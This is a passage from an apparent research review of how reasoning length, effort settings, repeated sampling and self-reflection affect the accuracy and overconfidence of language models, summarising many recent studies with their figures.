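| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% → 65.0% | 15.9% → 20.9% | 21.5% → 0% |

The most likely reason is that a model has more to reason from when it makes forecasts. It can start from last year's silver deficit, consider what might push the figure up or down, and widen the range accordingly. It has no comparable way to estimate how many Germans score above a certain threshold on a personality test. The background information may also have helped, but in Qin and Andriushchenko's examples it is only one sentence long and contains no figures.

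The size of the errors also matters. On questions from a US health survey, the models' median estimate was 18.0%, while the true median was 40.3%. If a model gives a range of 15% to 21% and the true value is 40%, widening the range to 12% to 24% makes the model more cautious but doesn't raise its coverage. On the news forecasts, most ranges already contained the true value, so more of the misses were probably close.

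Unusable answers complicate Hobor and colleagues' comparison. At low effort, DeepSeek's reasoning model failed to answer 88.8% of the questions because it used up its 2,000-token budget first. At high effort it answered all of them. Its median error rose from 5.9% to 24.2%, probably because the few questions it had answered at low effort were easy. Gemini 3 Pro's error rose, probably for the same reason. Harder questions entering the average may also partly explain the wider ranges at high effort. GPT-5.2 is an exception to the general result. Its median error fell from 70.6% to 37.3% with more effort, while its share of unusable answers changed by only a few points.

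Hobor and colleagues corrected the ranges with conformal prediction, the method Kim and colleagues used for search agents, and brought coverage close to 95% for most groups. The corrected ranges are four to ten times as wide as the originals. Hobor and colleagues report two to five times, but their formula extends the range by that many full widths on *each side* of the estimate. Compared with that correction, a few more points of coverage from higher effort would be a small improvement.

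### The length at which accuracy peaks

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *When More Is Less* that accuracy rises with the length of the chain of thought at first, then falls once the chain is too long. They attribute the fall to errors that accumulate from step to step. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several other studies that found the same inverted-U curve.

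If accuracy rises and then falls as traces get longer, overconfidence can change even when stated confidence doesn't. Suppose a model always states 85% confidence, and its accuracy is 60% with a short trace, 75% at the best length and 65% with a very long trace. Its overconfidence gap falls from 25 points to 10, then rises to 20. A study comparing the short and middle lengths would find that longer reasoning reduces overconfidence, while one comparing the middle and longest would find that it increases overconfidence. If confidence also grows with the reasoning budget, as *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) proposes, the gap would start to widen earlier.

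Wu and colleagues found that the best reasoning length increases with task difficulty and decreases with model capability. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) also derives the decrease with capability theoretically. A fixed budget can therefore be too short for one question and too long for another, and a benchmark average can hide both effects. A budget that suited o3-mini in 2025 could be much too long for a stronger model on the same questions.

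Studies that observe trace length without controlling it need more careful interpretation. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) finds that models write longer traces on questions they get wrong, and attributes this to the difficulty of those questions. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) controls for difficulty by comparing several traces for the same question. Choosing the longest trace instead of a random one lowered average accuracy by 5.4 to 18.8 points, depending on the model, while choosing the shortest usually raised it.

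That still doesn't show that the extra text caused the mistakes. A trace may be long because the model's first approach failed, in which case cutting it short would not have made the answer correct. Even so, a user who sees two answers to the same question shouldn't trust one more just because more reasoning came before it. Visible length has also become a poorer measure of how much a model reasons, because models with better pretraining can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, according to Wang and colleagues at OpenAI in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026).

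### Effort settings on current models

For models released in 2026, the best public figures on reasoning effort and overconfidence are indirect. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tests models on factual questions they are allowed to decline, and reports results for some models at more than one effort level. Its net score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining.

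Near the top of the effort range, the differences are tiny. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of questions correctly at its maximum setting and 67% at the one below. In the earlier version, *AA-Omniscience*, GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 44 at high effort and 43 at xhigh. These figures agree with Zhao and colleagues' finding that more thinking adds little on questions of recall, but they don't show how much changes between low and high effort.

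Differences between models are much larger. Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all questions that the model didn't get right:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{declined}}$$

Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort answered 68% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% wrongly, which gives a hallucination rate of roughly 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort has a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, so it must have answered about 59% correctly and only 5% wrongly. Fable got more questions right, but when it didn't get one right, it usually gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. The choice of model therefore affects this kind of overconfidence far more than the last increase in effort does.

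The same trade-off appears between versions of one model. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers and more wrong ones, but its net score is slightly lower. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 shows how performance changes with reasoning effort. To show whether higher effort also makes a model more overconfident, developers would have to report wrong and declined answers at each setting, or the model's stated confidence alongside its accuracy.

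## One long trace compared with many separate attempts

To use more tokens on a question, a user can extend a single trace or have the model attempt the question several times from scratch and compare the answers. Both methods can produce competing answers, and seeing them may be what makes a confidence estimate reliable.

Jakub Podolak and Rajeev Verma tested this idea in *Read Your Own Mind* (2025). They considered two explanations for a model's stated confidence. The model might have an internal estimate of its uncertainty that it can report, or it might have no such estimate and have to write out alternatives before its stated confidence means anything. If the second explanation is right, a long trace and a batch of separate samples serve much the same purpose.

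### Semantic entropy

Podolak and Verma compared stated confidence with semantic entropy, a measure closely related to agreement. To compute it, a researcher first samples several answers to the same question, with enough randomness for them to differ. The next step is to group the answers by meaning, so that "Cambridge" and "It's in Cambridge, England" count as one answer. The last step is to calculate the entropy of the group sizes:

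$$H = -\sum_{k} p_k \log p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$. Suppose a model is asked ten times where the Fitzwilliam Museum is, and it answers Cambridge six times, Oxford three times and London once. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.90. Ten matching answers would give 0, and ten different ones would give 2.30.

Agreement depends only on the size of the largest group of answers, while entropy also depends on how the other answers are spread. If six of ten answers are Cambridge, agreement is 0.6. Entropy is 0.67 if the other four answers are all Oxford, and 1.23 if they are four different cities.

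Podolak and Verma had GPT-4o-mini group the answers. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) uses a smaller model that judges whether one text implies another, and puts two answers in the same group only if each implies the other. The paper also notes that the method misses consistent errors, because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time has an entropy of zero.

Semantic entropy isn't a probability, so subtracting accuracy from it doesn't give an overconfidence gap. Podolak and Verma therefore compare the two methods by AUROC, which requires only a ranking, although they often call the result "calibration".

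### 270 questions with a forced budget

Podolak and Verma tested DeepSeek R1-32B, a Qwen model trained on R1's output, on 270 open-ended questions from five sets. Of these questions, 99 were school mathematics problems, 26 were competition problems, and 145 came from TriviaQA, SimpleQA and MMLU, most of which test factual recall. The researchers controlled the length of the trace by budget forcing. They prompted the model to keep re-evaluating its confidence as it reasoned and not to overestimate it. For semantic entropy, they sampled ten answers without reasoning.

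Without reasoning, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than guessing. Within 500 tokens of reasoning, the AUROC rose to 0.80 and accuracy rose from 41% to 63%. Podolak and Verma also compared the two methods when each used about 220 tokens per question.

| Questions | Method | Average tokens | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Stated confidence, no reasoning | 15 | 39% | 0.56 |
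| All | Stated confidence, one trace | 223 | 55% | 0.72 |
| All | Semantic entropy, ten answers | 218 | 37% | 0.88 |
| Factual | Stated confidence, no reasoning | 16 | 51% | 0.66 |
| Factual | Stated confidence, one trace | 223 | 53% | 0.84 |
| Factual | Semantic entropy, ten answers | 177 | 47% | 0.89 |
| Mathematics | Stated confidence, no reasoning | 15 | 27% | 0.59 |
| Mathematics | Stated confidence, one trace | 222 | 56% | 0.73 |
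| Mathematics | Semantic entropy, ten answers | 241 | 25% | 0.86 |

The factual questions are the most informative because the trace helped the model judge its answers while hardly improving them. Reasoning raised accuracy on these questions by only two points, but AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.84, close to the 0.89 for semantic entropy. On mathematics, stated confidence came close to semantic entropy only after about 3,500 tokens.

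The comparison on mathematics is less fair than the matching token counts suggest, because each method is scored on its own answers. Ten quick guesses produced the right answer to a quarter of the problems, while a single trace solved more than half. Mistakes among quick guesses may well be easier to spot than those that remain after reasoning.

The factual questions also vary widely in difficulty, with SimpleQA much harder than TriviaQA, so the model could have raised its AUROC just by recognising hard questions, as in Xia and colleagues' simulation. But the gap between its confidence in right and wrong answers grew with more reasoning within each of the five sets. This suggests that the gain didn't come only from telling one set from another, although the individual sets are small.

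### Better ranking, but still overconfident

With reasoning, the model's average confidence was about 95% when it was right and 80% when it was wrong. Its overall average was about 89%, but its accuracy was 63%, so it was still overconfident by 26 points.

The gap between confidence and accuracy shrank mostly because accuracy rose. The model was already highly confident in its right answers before it reasoned. If that confidence was about 95%, as it was afterwards, and the model was no more confident in its wrong answers, the original gap was at most 54 points, so it shrank by at most 28 points. The rise in accuracy accounts for 22 of those. The model got much better at ranking its answers by how likely they were to be right, but its average confidence fell by at most six points. A user could have used the confidence scores to decide which answers to check first, but should not have taken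 a score of 80% to mean an 80% chance of being right.

### An outside reader of the trace

If a model's stated confidence only summarises the alternatives in its trace, another model should be able to infer that confidence from the trace. Podolak and Verma had GPT-4o-mini read DeepSeek's traces, list the candidate answers, and predict which one DeepSeek would choose. They used the entropy of this prediction as an uncertainty score.

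With traces of about 3,400 tokens, the reader's score had an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for DeepSeek's own confidence. Podolak and Verma conclude that almost all of the confidence signal can be recovered from the trace.

The two numbers are weaker evidence for that conclusion than they appear. The rank correlation between the scores was only 0.57, so they often ranked the answers differently. Also, the prompt for listing candidates asked for the list to include both the correct answer and DeepSeek's final answer. These were the same option when DeepSeek was right but two separate options when it was wrong, and an extra option tends to raise entropy. The reader's score may therefore have contained information about correctness that didn't come from the trace.

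Podolak and Verma also conclude that the model has no internal estimate of uncertainty to report, but the poor AUROC without reasoning shows only that the model didn't output a useful one. The ten samples without reasoning show that its distribution of possible answers already contained information about its uncertainty.

### Why extending a finished trace can still fail

Yoon and colleagues found that adding "Wait" to finished traces brought no reliable improvement. This is compatible with Podolak and Verma's results because the two experiments mostly cover different parts of a trace. Podolak and Verma started from no reasoning, and most of the gain came in the first few hundred tokens, which a reasoning model would normally write.

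The paper's example about the Fitzwilliam Museum shows the difference, because the model raises the rival answers before any forced extension. In more than 200 words, it considers London, rejects Oxford and dismisses Manchester and Birmingham. After the added "Wait", it only starts a double-check and then answers Cambridge with 95% confidence.

Podolak and Verma report that AUROC on factual questions kept improving with longer reasoning budgets. Yoon and colleagues used the Brier score, which depends on how confident the model is as well as how well it ranks its answers. A model that ranks its answers slightly better but remains far too confident in the wrong ones may improve its Brier score only a little.

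### How twenty looks can be worth two

A long trace can return to a question many times and still be a narrow search, because each new look follows from the text of the earlier ones. A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much this kind of dependence can cost. Suppose a model takes $n$ looks at a question. Each look gives an estimate with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two estimates have correlation $r$. The variance of their average is

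$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1 + (n-1)r\bigr]$$

The average of $m$ independent looks would have variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent looks that the $n$ correlated ones are worth:

$$m = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

Twenty looks with a correlation of $r = 0.5$ are equivalent to 20/10.5, or about 1.9, independent looks. A hundred are equivalent to 1.98, and the limit for any number of looks is $1/r$, which is 2. With a correlation of 0.1, twenty looks would be equivalent to almost seven independent ones.

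This is only an illustration. The 0.5 is an assumption, and it is hard to say where one look within a trace ends and the next begins.

In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) apply the same formula to repeated sampling. Across a whole benchmark, they find correlations of about 0.4 to 0.6 between attempts at the same problem, because attempts at an easy problem all tend to succeed and attempts at a hard one all tend to fail. Among repeated runs on one problem, the remaining correlation is only 0.0007. Separate attempts at a single question are therefore nearly independent draws from the model's possible answers, unlike successive looks within a trace.

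Independent attempts still come from the same model and share the same gaps in knowledge. Bay and Yearick analysed 256 attempts by a small Llama model at each of 500 mathematics problems. At least one attempt was right on 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was right on only 45%. The vote had mostly settled after about 64 attempts. More attempts measure agreement more precisely, but if the model's most likely answer is wrong, they also make the vote more likely to select it.

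Changing the prompt or the model can make attempts more varied. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, used a different prompt template for each attempt. This lowered the correlation in 55 of 60 combinations of model and benchmark, by 16% on average. But different models still make many of the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families. Bay and Yearick cite an average error correlation of 0.39 for the panel, which makes the nine votes worth about 2.2 independent ones.

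### Early mistakes in a single trace

Several studies have compared parallel reasoning, in which a model makes separate attempts, with sequential reasoning, in which it continues one trace or builds each attempt on the last. Their results differ on which is more accurate for the same number of tokens.

In *ParaThinker*, Wen, Su and colleagues (2025) argue that a single trace gets stuck on its early steps, a problem they call "Tunnel Vision". To test this, they took a small R1-distilled model's wrong solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. They kept the first 100 to 1,600 tokens of each and had the same model continue from there. The longer the flawed beginning, the less often the model reached the right answer, even with plenty of tokens left.

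They then trained the model to write up to eight separate reasoning paths and merge them into one answer. The results depended heavily on the total token limit.

| Total token limit | Accuracy with one trace | Accuracy with eight paths |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 23.5% | 7.9% |
| 16,000 | 26.1% | 22.3% |
| 32,000 | 28.3% | 35.0% |
| 64,000 | 27.1% | 41.5% |
| 128,000 | 27.4% | 48.1% |

With a limit of 8,000 tokens, each of the eight paths had only 1,000, probably too few for a competition problem. At 32,000 tokens and above, the separate paths did better than the single trace, which stopped improving.

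The limits are maximums, so the two methods may have used different numbers of tokens. A single trace usually ends when the model has an answer, and a higher limit then makes no difference. The results show that raising the limit on one trace is a poor way to use a large budget, but they can't show how the model would have done if it had reasoned for 128,000 tokens.

Much of the gain came from having separate attempts rather than from the special training. A majority vote over eight ordinary traces of up to 16,000 tokens each reached 41.0%. With a larger seven-billion-parameter model, the vote and the trained system both reached 68.8%.

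### Results that favour sequential refinement

Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, found the opposite. They tested five open models on two years of AIME problems and on science questions from GPQA Diamond. Each model made three, six or nine attempts of up to 4,096 tokens, either separately or with each attempt continuing from the previous ones. The sequential attempts were more accurate in 43 of 45 comparisons. The largest difference was for Qwen3-235B on AIME 2025, which scored 76.7% with sequential attempts and 30.0% with separate ones.

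The 4,096-token cap on each attempt may explain much of the sequential advantage. A separate attempt that reaches the cap before finishing is wasted, while a sequential one can continue where the last attempt stopped. This would make the advantage largest on problems with long solutions. The median advantage was 16.6 percentage points on AIME, where solutions tend to be longer, and 2.5 points on GPQA. ParaThinker's eight paths also lost the comparison when each was very short. Both results are consistent with separate attempts needing enough tokens to finish, so the two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

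Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) provide a stronger case for sequential reasoning in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, because each attempt was long. They trained a 36-billion-parameter model to solve competitive programming problems, check its own solutions and revise them. A single solution took about 60,000 tokens and was right 34% of the time. With 160,000 tokens, repeated checking and revision reached about 49%, while separate solutions reached about 45%.

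Accuracy from sequential refinement then levelled off at around 55%, after about 500,000 tokens. Running 16 separate chains, each of up to 16 rounds, raised accuracy to 61% but used 7.6 million tokens per problem. Zhang and colleagues attribute the further gain to different chains exploring different strategies.

The model in this study had unusually good feedback. Before it learned to write solutions, Zhang and colleagues trained it to judge about 160,000 already-tested candidate programs. Each revision then started from a specific criticism of the previous solution. An ordinary model that rereads its work gets no comparable training. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) finds that extra rounds of self-refinement bring small gains for the resources they use, and mainly in mid-capability models.

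*Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (2025) compares sequential refinement with a mixed method that writes several drafts in parallel, condenses them and refines the result. With 442,000 tokens in total, the two methods scored almost the same on AIME 2024, at 90.4% and 90.6% respectively. The mixed method's longest chain of dependent steps was less than half as long, so its advantage was speed.

### Later attempts copy earlier ones

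In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) studied why the two methods perform differently. They compared the methods on competition mathematics and programming, using an equal number of solutions rather than an equal number of tokens. Separate attempts were more accurate, but accuracy alone doesn't show how widely a model has searched.

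Gu and colleagues tested three explanations for why separate attempts beat sequential ones. The one that fitted best was that models explore less once they can see their earlier answers. Using a vote or a set of tests to pick the best sequential attempt, as was done for separate attempts, didn't close the gap, so selection alone doesn't explain it. Confusion from long inputs also seems an unlikely cause, since adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code left Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy almost unchanged, at 63.2% against 62.2%.

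Sequential solutions were more alike than separate ones for every model tested. On programming problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash's solutions had an average similarity of 0.88 when it wrote them separately and 0.96 when it wrote them in sequence, on a scale where 1 means identical. The model also reasoned much less before each later solution, so the sequential method used fewer tokens. In one example, Qwen3-14B's seventh and eighth solutions used almost the same argument and both gave 147 instead of the correct answer, 735.

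When Gu and colleagues showed the models the errors from every test, including tests that are normally hidden, sequential attempts caught up with separate ones for two of three models. This fits Zhang and colleagues' results. Revising an answer seems to work well when each round brings new information. A general request to find problems in the last answer did no better than "Please re-answer", and it did worse on mathematics.

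Sharma and Chopra found a similar difference in variety when they asked a model to write jokes. Separate attempts covered a wider range of ideas, while sequential ones used a wider range of words. Variety of ideas is what matters when a task requires every correct answer. Guan and colleagues pooled 32 separate lists of timetables and got five times the coverage of one list.

When eight separate attempts agree, they provide some evidence about how consistently the model reaches that answer. Eight matching answers in one conversation provide much less, because the model could see and copy its first answer when it wrote the other seven. In the formula, the correlation between these answers may be close to 1.

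### Combining the two kinds of confidence

Studies of sequential and parallel reasoning mostly judge them by accuracy, so they don't show which leaves a model less overconfident. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, come closer to answering that question. They tested three reasoning models on 17 tasks in mathematics, science and the humanities, and compared the models' stated confidence with the agreement among their sampled answers as the number of samples grew.

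Both measures improved with more samples, but agreement was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones at the start and was still worse at moderate numbers of samples. Podolak and Verma's ten samples did better than stated confidence, but they came from a model that wasn't reasoning. Agreement between reasoned attempts can still be useful where answer-token probability fails, because each attempt is generated without access to the others' conclusions.

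Combining the two measures helped most. With only two samples, a combined score raised AUROC by up to 12 points on average and beat either measure alone, even when that measure used many more samples. The gains were largest in mathematics. A second attempt seems to add information that the first trace's stated confidence lacks, and further attempts add less and less.

Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories*, tried to get more information from each trace. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reason about multiple-choice questions without seeing the options, and measured how close in meaning the text near the end of each trace was to each option. Combined with stated confidence and an estimate of whether the model could reach the right answer, this score had a median AUROC of 0.78 with four traces, compared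 with 0.71 for agreement over eight traces.

Stated confidence added independent information in only 6 of 18 settings once the other two signals were included. This fits Podolak and Verma's suggestion that stated confidence largely summarises what is already in the trace.

In a pilot test on medical exam questions with Gemini 3.1 Pro, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.59, far below the 0.88 in Podolak and Verma's experiment. This may be because a strong model gives the same answer nearly every time, right or wrong, so entropy is low in both cases. Reading the traces more closely also has a limit. Boubnovski Martell and colleagues point out that no score based on the traces can recover the correct answer if none of them reaches it.

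## How often self-revision changes an answer

A model can reach several candidate answers within a single trace. Researchers have found that on mathematics problems, more than nine in ten reflections leave the answer unchanged. Reflection still removes a large share of wrong first answers on easier problems, so this figure understates its usefulness there, but it removes very few on the hardest problems.

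### Following each candidate answer

Kang and colleagues collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models. The problems came from five sets, ranging from MATH-500, the easiest, to two years of the AIME competition. A language model marked the candidate answers in the traces, and a program checked whether each one was right. Human reviewers agreed with about 94% of the 426 marked candidates they checked.

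Each step from one candidate to the next then falls into one of five types. In this example, the correct answer is 15:

| Step | Example | Type of reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Right to right | 15 → 15 | Confirmatory |
| Wrong to the same wrong answer | 12 → 12 | Confirmatory |
| Wrong to right | 12 → 15 | Corrective |
| Wrong to a different wrong answer | 12 → 9 | Neither |
| Right to wrong | 15 → 12 | Neither |

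Over 90% of reflections were confirmatory, and for most models fewer than 2% were corrective.

The 2% is a share of all reflections, including the many that started from a right answer. Most traces also contain several reflections. If the right answer is 15 and a trace has the candidates 12, 12, 15, 15, 15 and 15, only one of its five reflections is corrective. With an average of five reflections per trace, a rate of 2% means about one correction in every ten traces.

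### More errors fixed on easier problems

The share of wrong first answers that reflection corrects is a more informative measure. It can be calculated from the accuracy of the first candidate and of the final answer, both of which Kang and colleagues report. The result is net of any right answers that became wrong.

| Model | MATH-500: first → final accuracy | Errors removed | AIME 2025: first → final accuracy | Errors removed |
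|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 92.2% → 97.4% | 67% | 67.9% → 70.8% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 95.2% → 98.4% | 67% | 85.8% → 86.2% | 3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 90.9% → 93.9% | 33% | 74.5% → 77.0% | 10% |

Averaged over the five datasets, reflection after the first candidate answer raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the model, and used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens. But on MATH-500, it removed two thirds of the errors for two of these models.

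Some of those corrections may not be real. If the labelling model mistook an intermediate result for an answer, the real answer that followed would look like a correction. An early-stopping experiment by Kang and colleagues avoids this problem. They trained a small model to detect candidate answers and ended Qwen3-8B's reasoning at the first one. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 97.4% to 94.4%, so the error rate more than doubled. Across all five sets, stopping early reduced token use by 29.9% and accuracy by 3.8 points. When a second small model let the reasoning on some problems continue to a third candidate, the reductions were 24.5% and 2.9 points.

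*REIN* (2026) trains models to reflect on a draft and to withhold unreliable answers. Reflection corrected 82 of 747 wrong drafts (11.0%) and spoiled 22 of 2,454 right ones (0.9%). The net gain was 60 answers out of 3,201, or 1.9 points, so the effect looks smaller across all drafts than among the wrong ones alone.

### Corrections before the first answer

Counting answer changes from the first candidate answer misses any mistake that a model fixes before that. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, had GPT-5 label every step in the traces of four reasoning models, including the steps before an answer. They distinguish rethinking, which changes the approach, from rechecking, which verifies an existing result. Reflective steps often made up a third or more of a trace. For Qwen3-8B, 40% to 58% of reflective steps were rechecks, and about 85% to 95% of those rechecks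 only confirmed the earlier result.

The remaining 5% to 15% found an error, which is higher than Kang and colleagues' 2%, though the two studies count different things. *FoE* (2026) also suggests that models correct themselves mostly early on. It classified how models dealt with their errors and found that 67.1% of the cases within the first solution were true corrections. In later solutions, fake corrections and refusals to correct outnumbered true corrections.

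A reasoning trace can also make progress without any visible correction. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) cut a small R1-distilled model's traces at intervals of about 1,000 tokens and sampled completions from each point to estimate the chance of reaching a right answer. That chance generally rose, with occasional reversals, in traces that ended in a right answer. In failed traces it stayed low and erratic.

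Larger changes of strategy seem to be rare, at least in small models. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examined more than a million traces from models with up to eight billion parameters during reasoning training. About 6.3% contained a change of strategy, and those traces were usually less accurate. In contrast, *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* found that self-correction was associated with higher accuracy in the thinking version of Qwen3-4B. The models in *The Illusion of Insight* had at most 1,000 steps of reasoning training, so they may have been worse at correcting themselves.

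Prompting a model to reconsider when its next-token probabilities showed high uncertainty raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 8.4 points. Some of that gain could come just from giving the model a second attempt.

### Training on traces with more reflection

Models trained on long, reflective traces do better, which is odd if reflection seldom changes an answer. To find out why, Kang and colleagues cut correct traces after the first candidate answer, after the second, and so on up to the sixth. They then trained two ordinary models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on each version, using the same number of training tokens every time.

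When the traces came from Qwen3-8B, models trained on the longest version of the traces scored 4.05 points higher on average than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain and later reflection for 0.3, although the models used about 5,600 more tokens per trace on reflection. With traces from DeepSeek-R1, better first answers accounted for 2.65 points of the 3.8-point gain.

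Training on examples of successful correction didn't make the models better at correcting themselves. Kang and colleagues trained models on datasets in which 0% to 100% of the traces included a correction. Whatever the share, a wrong candidate answer was followed by a right one only 4% to 6% of the time.

These results matter for studies that compare reasoning models with ordinary ones. A reasoning model may have a smaller overconfidence gap because its first answers are better, even if its reflection adds nothing.

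### What keeps a model checking

Models tend to check their answers more on easier problems than on harder ones, where they are more likely to be wrong. Kang and colleagues found this pattern in six of eight models, all except gpt-oss-20b and the smaller Qwen model distilled from R1. Qwen3-8B, for example, produced an average of 6.9 candidate answers per trace on MATH-500 but 4.3 on the harder AIME 2024. Long and colleagues also found the highest share of reflective steps on MATH-500.

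The pattern reverses when reflection is measured in tokens, with all eight models writing more of it on AIME 2024 than on the easier MATH-500. For Qwen3-8B, each reflection took roughly 1,100 tokens on AIME and 400 on MATH-500. So "more reflection on easy problems" means that checks are more frequent and take up a larger share of the trace, but each one is shorter.

Dang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The First Impression Problem*, found that a model's initial guess is one reason it keeps checking its answer. They measured this guess by having reasoning models answer 64 times without thinking, then compared these answers with the one the model reached by reasoning. When asked how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", DeepSeek-R1 tended to guess two, but when it reasoned, it counted three and then kept rechecking that correct answer.

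The tasks included counting letters, logic questions and AIME problems. Traces were 21% to 43% longer on the half of the questions where the guess was further from the reasoned answer. The length up to the first answer was about the same in both halves, so the extra length came from reflection rather than harder questions.

Two experiments with R1-Distill-Qwen-14B tested whether the guess causes the extra reflection. In one, Dang and colleagues deleted the question from the prompt as soon as the model had reached an answer. The remaining reasoning became 31% to 53% shorter, and accuracy hardly changed on the letter-counting tasks. Accuracy rose by 3 points on AIME 2024 and 10 on AIME 2025, but each set has only 30 problems, so these gains amount to one and three more correct answers. Deleting the question also made it harder for the model to check its answer, which would shorten reflection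 regardless of its cause.

The other experiment is more convincing because it changed the guess itself. Dang and colleagues trained the model on false statements about the letter counts it would be tested on. Its traces averaged 455 tokens and its accuracy was 83.4%, compared with 356 tokens and 89.5% for a model trained on false statements about other words. Training on true statements shortened traces from 601 to 412 tokens and raised accuracy from 67.0% to 76.6%.

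A model can therefore check its answer many times because its quick guess conflicts with its careful derivation. Such a conflict is sometimes a good reason to doubt the derivation, but not in letter counting, where DeepSeek-R1's guesses were right 56% of the time and its reasoned answers 99%.

### The same kind of failure after reflecting

In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) gave eight models a task with many acceptable answers, unlike a mathematics problem, which has one right answer that a model can test against the question. The models had to supply new items for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of trick questions used in psychology. In one well-known item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball seems to cost 10 cents but actually costs 5. A valid new item needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right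 one, and it couldn't copy an existing item from the test.

In each of the 64 sessions, a model was asked for four items, either invented or adapted from existing puzzles. Three language models judged the items, and an item failed if any of them objected. The model that wrote the items then had to explain each failure, write advice for itself and replace the failed items. In another condition, it just tried again.

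The average pass rate rose from 23.0% to 44.1%. It could not have fallen, because only failed items were replaced and valid ones stayed in the total. About 27% of the replacements passed, not much more than the 23% of first attempts. For invented items, about 13% of replacements passed, compared with 17% of first attempts. For adapted puzzles, 44% of replacements passed, compared with 29% of first attempts, so reflection may have helped there. Simply trying again did as well as two of the three kinds of written advice.

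When a replacement failed, it failed in the same way as before 85% of the time. Because a few kinds of failure were very common, random draws from the same mix would have matched 75% of the time. The models therefore repeated their mistakes more often than chance predicts, even after describing them.

In Weatherhead and colleagues' results for individual models, those marketed for reasoning and the others both gained an average of 22 points from reflection. This supports the conclusion that reasoning models had no advantage, but not the researchers' claim that they gained slightly less. Another limitation is that the judges agreed only moderately with human reviewers.

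This is consistent with Guan and colleagues' finding that rechecking a finished list of timetables or subsets added almost no new ones. In both cases, the model had to find something it had not yet written down, and rereading what it had written helped little.

### Why wrong answers have longer traces

In *U-Space* (2026), the median trace for a wrong answer was 1.3 to 4.8 times as long as for a right one, depending on the benchmark. The obvious explanation is that hard questions cause both longer traces and more mistakes. Suppose a model writes 2,000 tokens on every easy question and gets 90% right, and writes 8,000 on every hard question and gets 50% right. With equal numbers of each, its wrong answers average 7,000 tokens and its right answers about 4,100, even though length has no effect on accuracy in this example.

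A model's familiarity with a problem could have the same effect. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* cites evidence that the length of a reasoning trace often reflects how close the problem is to the training data rather than how complex it is.

*Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) tested whether difficulty is the full explanation. Its main comparison covers six reasoning models built on Qwen2.5, ten sets of questions and three confidence prompts. Treating a shorter trace as a sign of higher confidence gave an average AUROC within two or three points of the average for stated confidence.

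To control for difficulty, the researchers gave one of the models 10,000 mathematics problems that GPT-4o had sorted into difficulty levels. Right answers had longer traces at higher levels, as the simple explanation predicts. But within each level, trace length still distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than chance. The levels are coarse, so problems in the same level still differ somewhat in difficulty.

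*ShorterBetter* (2025) uses a stricter control, comparing attempts at the same problem. With two small R1-distilled models, wrong attempts were on average 5,541 and 5,910 tokens longer than right ones. The problem's difficulty can't explain this difference, but a failed first approach could account for both the extra length and the mistake.

Devic and colleagues also tested whether wrong answers had longer traces because of the training method. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, divides the penalty for a wrong answer by the answer's length, so it penalizes long wrong answers less per token. The researchers trained one model with GRPO and another with a version that omits this division. In the second model, wrong answers to TriviaQA questions still had longer traces, averaging 1,314 characters against 1,003 for right ones.

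Devic and colleagues conclude that length becomes a useful signal only after reasoning training. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, disputes this. On MATH-500, the AUROC of length averaged 0.872 for four reasoning models and 0.878 for four models that were not reasoning. Althoubi attributes the disagreement to the type of question, because length varies widely on open-ended mathematics but much less on the multiple-choice and knowledge questions that Devic and colleagues mostly used.

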